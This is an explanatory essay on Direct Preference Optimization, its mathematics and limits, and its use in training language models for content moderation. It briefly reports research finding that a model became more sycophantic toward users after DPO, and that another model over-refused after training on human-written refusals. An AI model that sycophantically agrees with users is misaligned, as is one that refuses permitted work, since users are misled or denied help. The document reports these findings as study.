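# Direct Preference Optimization and whether preference-aligned models make better moderators

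## Moderation by language models, and what training on preferences means

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. It dates from 2023, and developers use it mostly to make chatbots more helpful and less prone to harmful answers. Companies now also use language models for content moderation, which means deciding whether a message breaks a rule and what to do about it. Preference training that makes a model a more pleasant chatbot does not necessarily make it a better moderator.

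Platforms have used machine-learning classifiers for moderation since around 2016 (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). Large language models (LLMs) are a newer tool, and they are displacing human moderators. Meta wants AI to take over more than 90% of its review work for some kinds of content by the end of 2026 (The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, citing the Financial Times). In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true, because what counts as a mistake depends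 on who judges the moderation decisions.

### The two jobs

Moderation covers two jobs that call for different skills, and the first is judging a message against a rule. The EU's Digital Services Act, quoted in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), defines content moderation to include detecting illegal posts, demoting or removing them, and suspending the accounts behind them. Suppose a reader of a news site answers another with "Only an idiot would believe that study", and the site bans personal attacks. The moderator has to decide whether this is an attack on a person or a rude remark about a study, and then whether to leave it, hide it or delete it. A guard model does the same sort of judging inside an AI product by classifying the prompts users send to another model, or that model's answers, as harmful or not.

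A moderator's other job is to reply to users, and a model that labels insults almost perfectly could still write replies that make people angrier. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, call this job conversational moderation. The moderator talks with the person causing trouble and tries to steer the discussion somewhere better. For example, it might leave the comment about the study up and reply, "You seem to doubt this study. Which part of it looks weak to you?" Cho and colleagues ask whether such a moderator makes users more cooperative and respectful, and whether it is fair and gives specific feedback.

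### How a chat model is made

Developers train a chat model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text from the words before it. In doing so it picks up patterns of language, including, as Wisniak notes, those of hate speech and incitement. At this stage the model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Given the insult about the study and the rule against personal attacks, it might continue with a second insult.

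Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce example answers. For a moderator, an example might contain a comment, a rule, the correct verdict and a sentence of reasoning.

Good examples take a lot of work to write, and they don't show the model what is wrong with a bad answer. So developers also collect preference pairs. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Each pair consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Comparing answers is quicker than writing them, and people can often pick the better one without being able to say what standard they used.

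In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people cannot compare as many answers as the training needs, so developers use the preference pairs they have collected to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers as people would. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. DPO's loss works directly on the preference pairs, so DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

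A program can build preference pairs from an existing labelled dataset, or another model can choose the preferred response, because the mathematics doesn't require a person to make the comparison.

### What "preference-aligned moderator" can mean

The phrase "preference-aligned model" can describe a general-purpose assistant. Its developer trained it on preferences about chat (which answer is more helpful or less harmful), and somebody later put moderation rules in its prompt. Perhaps none of its preference pairs involved moderation.

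Training on preferences can also mean training a moderator on pairs of answers built from labels. The developer starts with messages whose correct labels are known and collects a model's attempts at judging them. An attempt that reaches the correct label becomes the preferred answer, and one that misses it becomes the rejected answer. Nobody has expressed a preference between the two, so "preference" refers only to the format of the data.

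"Preference-aligned" can also describe a moderator trained on evaluators' choices between two verdicts with explanations, or between two replies to a heated thread. Most people would take the phrase to mean this, but this kind of moderator has the least direct evidence about its performance.

Success in one of these cases is weak evidence of success in the others. When a general-purpose assistant moderates well, the reason may be its size or pretraining. Preference training may even have made it worse, for example by making it too quick to label content harmful. Only comparing the same model before and after preference training can show whether that training helped. When training on pairs built from labels raises a model's score, correct labels are useful in this form, but plain SFT on the same labels might have worked as well. Evaluators may choose a verdict because its explanation is polite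 or long, or because they disagree with the official label.

Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared the judgments of 863 registered users on ten real comments from AOL's comment sections with the earlier verdicts of professional moderators. Users chose to publish in 66% of their decisions, while the professionals had approved half of the comments. The two groups agreed 54% of the time, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.086, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In just over a third of their decisions to publish, users said that the comment was uncivil but that removing it would be disproportionate, so part of the disagreement was about what justifies removal. The study used only ten comments, shown without their threads, and one professional verdict for each. Still, a model trained on those professionals' labels and one trained on those users' choices would learn from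 data that conflict on nearly half of the decisions.

Evaluators also disagree with each other. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of its authors independently compared verdicts by the models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 under the rules of the social network Bluesky. When one model called the content rude and the other called it safe, the two authors agreed on which verdict was better in only 40% of cases.

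### What "better" can mean

The commonest test of a moderator is agreement with labels. Say that human moderators have labelled 100 comments, and a model then judges the same ones:

| | Model flags | Model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: breaks the rule | 15 | 5 |
| Humans: acceptable | 10 | 70 |

Precision, the share of the model's flags that are correct, is 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall, the share of real violations that the model catches, is 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower one, and here it is 0.67. For the acceptable comments, F1 is 0.90. Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, is 0.78, and it gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, is 85%, but a model that passes every comment would score 80%, with a recall of zero and a macro-F1 of 0.44.

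Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters after allowing for chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With the model treated as a second rater, the two raters disagree on 15% of comments. Their 200 verdicts contain 45 flags and 155 passes, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ about 35% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.35, or 0.57. Researchers mostly use alpha to compare human annotators with one another, and when it is low, the labels are an unreliable standard for judging any model.

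A moderator can also be better by following a written policy more closely. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), of Reddit, tested this in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* on more than 193,000 moderation decisions by a model. They had a second language model check whether each decision followed from the written rules. In a random sample, the decisions had an F1 of only 46% against human labels, but the checker found 92% of them defensible. In a sample weighted towards contested cases, the figures were 54% and 87%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because F1 ignores correct approvals while the defensible share counts every decision. In the contested sample, the model and humans agreed on about 66% of decisions, which is still about 21 points below the defensible share. However, the checker was itself a language model, and a decision counted as defensible even when the rules could also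 have supported the opposite one.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examines how users respond to moderation, using 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users were more likely to comply, meaning that they neither went quiet nor kept having posts removed, after a notice from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account or a shared team account. The differences in estimated probability were modest, at 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. The data are observational, and the study identified bots by "bot" or "auto" in the username, which does not show whether they used a language model. Over half of the bots' notices concerned account problems such as too little karma, Reddit's reputation score, compared with about 15% of those from personal accounts, but users were still more likely to comply after a bot's notice within each type of violation.

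### Huang's case against accuracy

The remaining standard is legitimacy, which means that people accept a moderator's authority, or have good reason to. Huang (2025) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that legitimacy should replace accuracy as the main goal.

Huang argues that accuracy is in practice measured against the verdicts of human moderators, who disagree. Judges disagree too; of the 43 free-speech cases Huang counts at the US Supreme Court in the twenty years to June 2024, 26 had dissents. Raising precision also usually lowers recall, so silencing fewer innocent people usually means letting more abuse through. A score can reflect how that trade-off was made but can't justify it. Huang adds that even a system that is right 99.99% of the time would be worrying if its few errors fell mostly on one minority.

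Huang objects mainly that an overall score mixes easy cases with hard ones. Easy cases have clear answers and make up most of the work, and a moderator should handle them accurately, quickly and transparently. A case becomes hard when the facts are unclear, when the rules are vague or conflict, or when applying a rule literally would work against its purpose. "William is such a Cheesehead" may be a friendly remark about a Green Bay Packers fan or an old slur against the Dutch. Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam under its rule on child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance. Huang argues that moderators earn acceptance for such decisions by giving good reasons and a fair chance to contest them. A model could gain several points of F1 by getting better at detecting spam while getting worse at hard cases.

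Huang concludes from this that language models should sort the hard cases from the easy ones, draft explanations, brief human reviewers and help users take part. Huang says they should not replace experts on hard cases, and that cost and delay make them a poor replacement for ordinary reviewers and older classifiers on easy ones. Platforms have not followed the advice about ordinary reviewers, and Bernard lists lower costs among their reasons.

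The best reply to Huang is that outcomes matter to people in hard cases too. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about posts chosen because people disagreed about them. They attributed each decision at random to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants' ratings of a decision's legitimacy differed by up to 7.4 points out of 20 depending on whether they agreed with it. The largest difference between any two processes was 1.8 points, with the expert panel rated above the algorithm.

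This weakens Huang's case for procedure more than it strengthens the case for accuracy. If a post splits the public, every verdict will please one side and annoy the other, however accurate the moderator. The participants were also bystanders who read short descriptions of each process, with no full explanation and no chance to appeal, so the experiment did not test what Huang recommends. Who decides does seem to matter somewhat when people dislike the outcome. *Public opinion on who should do content moderation* (Martel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans about moderators whose decisions they disagreed with, and respondents still considered small juries of experts the most legitimate.

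A second reply is that Huang's own scheme depends on accuracy, because somebody has to sort the easy cases from the hard ones, and that sorting will produce false positives and false negatives. Some cases may also be hard only because the rules are short. When O'Herlihy and Català had identical decisions checked against more detailed versions of one community's rules, the share of ambiguous decisions fell by 10.8 percentage points. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed written definitions cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. However, consistency between models does not mean that users will be satisfied, and a more detailed rule moves some of the argument to the people who write it.

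The part of Huang's argument that still holds applies directly to preference training. A preference pair built from labels treats one verdict as right and the other as wrong. This is harmless in easy cases, but when the rules would support either verdict, the pair trains the model away from a defensible answer, and the change will count as an improvement in a test that uses the same labels.

### Trust in automated moderators

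People tend to say they trust automated moderators less than human ones. In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) ran a two-day experiment on a simulated social network and found that participants saw less accountability and had less trust in the decision when an AI moderated comments than when other users did. Opinion was more divided in the survey by Pan and colleagues, where 51% named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four processes, but 30% found it the most trustworthy and 34% the least.

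Much of this research concerns automation in general, and distrust of a keyword filter may not carry over to a system that can explain its decisions. In work that Bernard describes, Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School and his collaborators tested language models. Participants played users whose post had been removed, and they again rated the models below human moderators. The researchers concluded that language models can build trust when they explain a decision and help the user understand the rules, which makes them more promising for replying to users than for judging posts.

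## How Direct Preference Optimization works

A moderator that labels comments and one that replies to users can go through the same DPO training. In both cases, training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the training rule from the objective that RLHF already used. The derivation shows why DPO needs no separate reward model and what happens when evaluators disagree.

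### From choices to rewards

Suppose that a prompt contains the comment "Only an idiot would believe that study" and the site's rule against personal attacks, and that the model has to answer "remove" or "keep". Write x for the prompt and y for an answer. The derivation assumes that every answer has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good people find it. Nobody can observe this number, but developers can observe people's choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two:

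P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, people choose each answer half the time. If the reward for "remove" is higher by 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), they choose it 80% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both rewards does not change these probabilities.

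The Bradley-Terry model assumes that everyone shares the same reward scale and treats disagreement as noise, which is a strong assumption for moderation. It represents an 80% share for removal with the same number whether every evaluator leans towards removal but sometimes decides otherwise, or a fifth of them firmly believe the comment should stay.

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred answer in a pair and y⁻ is the rejected one. The loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the preferred answer far above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer far above the preferred one. DPO's loss has the same form.

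### The objective and its exact solution

Next, RLHF trains the chat model to earn high rewards without moving far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. In symbols, the training should

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. E is an average over prompts and over the answers that π generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/ref(y | x)) over those answers, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. Beta (β) sets how heavily the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, without this penalty the model can drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce the same high-scoring answer every time.

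Developers normally use reinforcement learning here, because they can't differentiate through the step in which a model picks its words. But the problem has an exact solution on paper:

best(y | x) = ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β makes the factor grow faster with the reward, so even a slight advantage in reward changes the probabilities a lot.

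Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into log(π/(ref · exp(r/β))). The denominator is Z(x) times the "best" distribution above, so the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ best) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero exactly when its two distributions match, so the minimum is at π = best.

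Researchers knew this formula before 2023 but could do little with it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) could write about 10^90 different answers of 20 tokens each.

### How the normalising term disappears

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it:

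r(x, y) = β log(best(y | x)/ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term is still there, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. When two answers to the same prompt go into that model, β log Z(x) cancels:

P(A beats B) = σ(β log(best(A | x)/ref(A | x)) − β log(best(B | x)/ref(B | x)))

This equation describes people's choices through two language models alone. All that remains is to put the model in training in place of the unknown best model, and to adjust it until it makes the observed choices as probable as possible. That is the DPO loss, which training averages over all the preference pairs:

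loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/ref(y⁻ | x)))

The quantity β log(π(y | x)/ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive if the answer has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less so. DPO thus trains a single network as both the language model and the reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function has an equivalent that can be written this way, provided the reference model gives every answer at least some probability. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, because they then lead to the same choices and the same optimal model. Each family of equivalent functions contains exactly one with the form of an implicit reward.

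DPO and RLHF are equivalent at the optimum, but real training relies on limited data and an imperfect model of how people choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes results suggesting that DPO's merits relative to two-stage RLHF depend on how flexible the model is, how much data there is and how wrong the assumptions are.

### What a training step changes

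Training follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest as the model's parameters change. Writing s(y) for the implicit reward and ∇ for the gradient, the DPO gradient for one pair is

∇loss = −β · σ(s(y⁻) − s(y⁺)) · (∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x))

Each step goes against this gradient, so the last bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight σ(s(y⁻) − s(y⁺)) is between 0 and 1. It is above a half when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward, meaning the model has ordered the pair wrongly, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred answer's implicit reward rises further above the rejected one's.

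In the example, suppose the reference model gives "remove" and "keep" 50% each, β is 0.1 and an evaluator chose "remove". At the start, the trained model equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. If training has raised "remove" to 60%, the weight is 0.49. If training on other pairs has lowered it to 1%, the weight is 0.61. These differences are modest because the implicit reward can't change much for a one-word verdict. In a long answer, changes add up over hundreds of tokens, so the weights vary much more.

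The weighting also keeps training stable. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without it could cause the language model to degenerate. This is probably because training can then keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model already ranks correctly. DPO's weight depends only on how the model currently orders a pair, whereas GuardReasoner (discussed below) adds extra weight for hard cases.

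"Ordered wrongly" has a narrower meaning here than a moderator's operator might expect, because implicit rewards measure how much training has changed each verdict's probability. Suppose the reference model gives "remove" a 20% probability, and training raises it to 40%. "Remove" now has the higher implicit reward, so DPO counts the pair as correctly ordered, but the model would still answer "keep" if it picked the more probable verdict. A developer who tracks only how often the implicit rewards are in the right order could overestimate the moderator's accuracy.

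The loss also depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that the preferred answer can therefore become less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster, one of the failures the next section covers. This can happen when the model writes explanations, but not when it chooses between two bare verdicts, because their probabilities add up to 1 and one has to rise when the other falls.

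### The training pipeline and the choice of beta

The standard pipeline starts with an SFT model and pairs of its own answers that people have compared. The developer freezes a copy of the SFT model as the reference and trains the original on the pairs with the DPO loss. The model generates no text during this training. Because the reference model never changes, the developer can compute its probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half.

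Developers often want to reuse a public set of pairs that another model wrote. Rafailov and colleagues advise using that model as the reference if it is available. If it isn't, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers alone and use it as the reference, so that the pairs look like text it might have produced. OpenAI's developer guide, *Direct preference optimization*, also recommends SFT on some of the preferred answers before DPO.

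Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and said they had barely tuned it. OpenAI's service accepts values from 0 to 2. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference model. This can be confusing, because β multiplies the log-ratios in the loss and a larger multiplier sounds like a stronger push. But the data fix how large the gap in implicit reward should be, and a larger β produces that gap with a smaller change in the probabilities.

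Lambert notes that DPO's final distance from the reference model is static, because the dataset and the chosen β together imply one optimal solution. Some reinforcement-learning runs instead adjust the penalty for moving away from the reference during training. In practice, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data also affect DPO's final distance, because training may stop well before it reaches the optimum.

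### Two verdicts: remove and keep

With only two possible answers, it is easy to work out where DPO leads. Let p be the trained model's probability of "remove" and p₀ the reference model's. The log-odds of "remove" are log(p/(1 − p)). Write d for the change in these log-odds since the reference model:

d = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))

When an evaluator chooses "remove", the gap between the two implicit rewards is β log(p/p₀) − β log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)), which equals βd, where d is the change in log-odds. The loss is therefore −log σ(βd) for a vote to remove and −log σ(−βd) for a vote to keep. This is the loss used in logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no predictions, with the change in log-odds in place of the log-odds.

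Now suppose that 80% of evaluators choose "remove" for this comment. The average loss is

−0.8 log σ(βd) − 0.2 log σ(−βd)

and it is lowest when σ(βd) equals 0.8. That requires βd = log 4, so d = (log 4)/β. In terms of odds, the optimum is the reference model's odds multiplied by 4 to the power 1/β. If the reference is even and β is 0.1, the odds of "remove" are 4^10, or 1,048,576 to 1, and its probability is about 0.999999.

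Ordinary cross-entropy, the loss used in SFT, gives a very different answer on the same votes. The average loss is then −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), and its minimum is at p = 0.8, the share of evaluators who chose "remove". The same calculation for other levels of agreement, again with an even reference, gives these probabilities of "remove":

| Evaluators choosing "remove" | Cross-entropy | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
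|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.999999 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.997 | above 0.999999 |

DPO can thus preserve the majority's verdict but lose how strongly people agreed on it. At a β of 0.1, its verdict looks almost certain whether a comment splits evaluators 60 to 40 or nearly all of them agree. Barnoy's users voted to publish in 66% of their decisions. If a single comment divided people in that proportion, the optimal DPO model would publish it with 99.9% probability.

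This matters most when a model passes hard cases to people, as Huang recommends. A platform might let the model act alone whenever its probability is above 95% and send the rest to human reviewers. A model trained with cross-entropy would send the comment with a 60–40 split to a reviewer, but one trained with DPO at this setting would act alone, although 40% of evaluators disagreed with the verdict.

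In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed the same effect in RLHF, which has the same optimum as DPO. They show that the trained model reproduces people's preferences exactly when β is 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability. If β is 0.1 instead, any preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the model's output no longer reflects minority preferences.

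Setting β to 1 doesn't fully solve the problem, because reference models rarely give two responses equal probability. When Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B each write two responses to a prompt, the model usually gave one of them nearly all of the probability the two shared. They suspect that differences in length were partly responsible, so the imbalance may be smaller when the responses are only verdicts. But suppose the reference model gives "remove" a probability of only 10%. With β at 1, an 80% vote for removal multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 4, which raises the probability of "remove" to 31%. The model would keep a comment that four in five evaluators wanted to remove. With β at 0.1, the probability of "remove" rises to nearly 100%, which follows the majority but no longer reflects its size. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that removes the reference model's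 influence on ordinary text. In their experiments, it brought models 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did, on a measure they devised.

The figure of 0.999999 describes the end point of training with plenty of votes on each comment, but real training usually stops earlier. Xiao and colleagues add that learned rewards are imperfect and that β may usefully correct their scale, in which case its distorting effect is fairly small. In principle, multiplying the change in log-odds by β and applying σ recovers the original 0.8. This requires the reference model's probability, so a system that reads only the trained model's probability cannot do it.

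Cross-entropy preserves the 80% only if the developer trains on the individual votes. Many moderation datasets keep only one label per comment, and if that label is the majority vote, SFT pushes the probability towards 1 as well.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three writing tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They mainly compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm usually used in RLHF at the time.

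The first task was to continue a film review positively. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews from the film site IMDb, gave it 25,000 openings of two to eight tokens and had it write four continuations of each. They then used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive continuation in each of the six possible pairs per opening. Because no person compared the continuations, these pairs resemble ones built from labels more than ones built from evaluators' choices.

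Because the classifier supplied the true reward in this experiment, Rafailov and colleagues could measure exactly how much reward each method earned and how far it moved the model from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned the most reward at every distance. It even beat a version of PPO that had access to the classifier's own scores, which suggests that DPO optimised their shared objective better on this small problem.

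For the second task, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, using human preferences that other researchers had collected. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with summaries written by people. When the models always chose the most probable next word, DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%. When the models chose words more randomly, PPO's results could fall to the level of the base model, while DPO's held up much better. The team then tested both models on news articles, which neither had seen in this training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

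People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference changed with the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. The human raters agreed with each other 65% of the time on this comparison, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with them.

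The third task was to answer a user's question. The data came from Anthropic's set of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses, one of which a person had marked as better. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses to obtain a reference model, then applied DPO. GPT-4 judged whether the resulting answers were more helpful than the preferred responses in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those responses. It did about as well as or better than a procedure that takes far more computation, in which the model writes 128 answers and a reward model picks the best.

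The dialogue test is the weakest evidence against PPO. It included only one PPO model, a publicly available one that the researchers could not get to perform better than the base model. They therefore used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO. Xiao and colleagues cite later studies that found RLHF with a reward model to be better than DPO.

All three tasks involved generating open-ended text, which is closer to writing a moderator's replies than to making its decisions. None measured whether a model applied a rule correctly.

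### DPO in 2025 and 2026

According to Lambert, most openly available "aligned" models had only gone through SFT when DPO appeared in May 2023, and developers took until the autumn to find data and settings that worked. DPO then became popular through models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, largely because groups without a reinforcement-learning team could use it.

DPO is now usually one of several training stages, and developers disagree about where to put it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model that goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports one pass of DPO straight after distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, with SFT and reinforcement learning to follow. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open Swiss model family that goes through DPO after reinforcement learning.

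People now make few of the comparisons. Lambert says that most modern DPO uses preferences labelled by a strong model. Some pipelines don't judge the answers one by one. *Olmo 3* relies on "delta learning", which assumes that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The same paper found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after the DPO stage.

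The Apertus developers, who described their method in unusual detail, used 245,898 pairs. A pool of 24 models wrote the answers, and a large Qwen model scored each one from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one and the lowest the rejected one. The developers trained their 70-billion-parameter model first on these fixed pairs and then with online DPO, in which the model in training writes new answers to each prompt, a judge model scores them, and the best and worst form a new pair. They started with the fixed pairs because online DPO alone made this model's answers short and brittle. The 8-billion-parameter model had only online DPO.

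Their β was 25 for the fixed pairs and 0.1 online, but these values are on different scales because the loss for fixed pairs divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. For an answer of 250 tokens, a β of 25 on the average per token equals a β of 0.1 on the total. Settings from different reports are therefore comparable only if the loss has the same form.

The preference stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over a suite of benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 55.3% to 61.2%. Safety scores rose by 3.9 and 5.4 points, respectively. The developers also compared how several kinds of training affected a skill moderators need, following written instructions. Starting each time from the same SFT version of the smaller model, they tested whether it obeyed explicit constraints on its answers, such as a required format. DPO on fixed pairs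 left the score unchanged at about 80%. Online DPO raised it to 86.1%, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks of the constraints raised it to 85.8%. Online DPO after reinforcement learning gave 89.6%. Learning from its own current answers seems to have helped the model a good deal.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar lesson about refusals. The model's developers built more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety, and trained for one pass at a β of 0.1. For unsafe requests, they first used refusals written by people as the preferred answers. The model then refused too often and lost other abilities, because the human wording was improbable under the SFT model and training had to change the model a lot to make it likely. When they used refusals that the model had written itself, guided by an added instruction, it learned to decline unsafe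 requests without these side effects. A developer who trains a moderator on explanations written by expert reviewers could run into the same problem.

Developers often skip preference training when a program can check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends going straight to reinforcement learning for such tasks because preference tuning "shapes taste well and correctness poorly". By that reasoning, DPO suits a moderator's replies better than its verdicts, at least in easy cases that have a correct label. The Apertus results weaken this argument a little, since a judge model's preferences did as well as automatic checks on a task with checkable answers.

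Lambert thinks developers can get a good model with DPO, though not a top one. The method is simple and stable, but training on a fixed dataset limits what the model can learn, and most large labs have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. Smaller teams, which would include many that build moderation tools, still have good reason to use it.

OpenAI offers DPO for three models, GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, and its guide suggests using it for summaries and for getting the tone of chat messages right. But the company is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026, it stopped letting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there start doing so, and on 2 July it also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

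Existing fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set the retirement of GPT-4.1 nano for 23 October 2026, and OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for 14 January 2027. A company that used DPO to train a moderator on one of these models will have to replace the moderator by that model's retirement date, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI. If it wants to use DPO again, the obvious choice is a model with downloadable weights, which it can train and keep running itself.

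## Where DPO goes wrong on a fixed set of comparisons

DPO usually trains on a fixed file of preference pairs and learns nothing about people's judgments beyond what the file contains. The two-verdict example assumed many votes on each comment, but in practice a pair often has only one vote, which causes problems.

### Unanimous pairs

In that example, the optimal change in the log-odds of "remove" was log(q/(1 − q))/β from an even start, where q is the share of evaluators who chose "remove". This grows without limit as q approaches 100%. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that when everyone prefers one answer, DPO's optimum gives the other a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, the setting meant to keep the model near the reference model.

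Small samples make this common. If 80% of all possible evaluators would remove a comment, there is a 51% chance that three evaluators picked at random will all vote to remove it. DPO then treats the comment as if every evaluator would remove it. Pairs with only one vote are always unanimous, and so are pairs built from labels, because the correct label always wins.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO drops the reward model and so loses that protection. They demonstrated the problem with three possible answers, a, b and c, and one vote on each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO moved all the probability to a at every value of β they tried. They also found that DPO drives the probability of an answer that never wins towards zero. This matters for language models because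 most answers appear in the data at most once.

Their repair, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives each pair a finite target. If h is the gap between the two implicit rewards divided by β, the IPO loss is (h − 1/(2β))², so training stops widening the gap once it reaches 1/(2β). With two verdicts and a share q of votes for "remove", the optimal change in log-odds is (2q − 1)/(2β). From an even reference, this gives the following probabilities of "remove":

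| Evaluators choosing "remove" | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.999999 | 0.95 |
| 95% | above 0.999999 | 0.989 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.993 |

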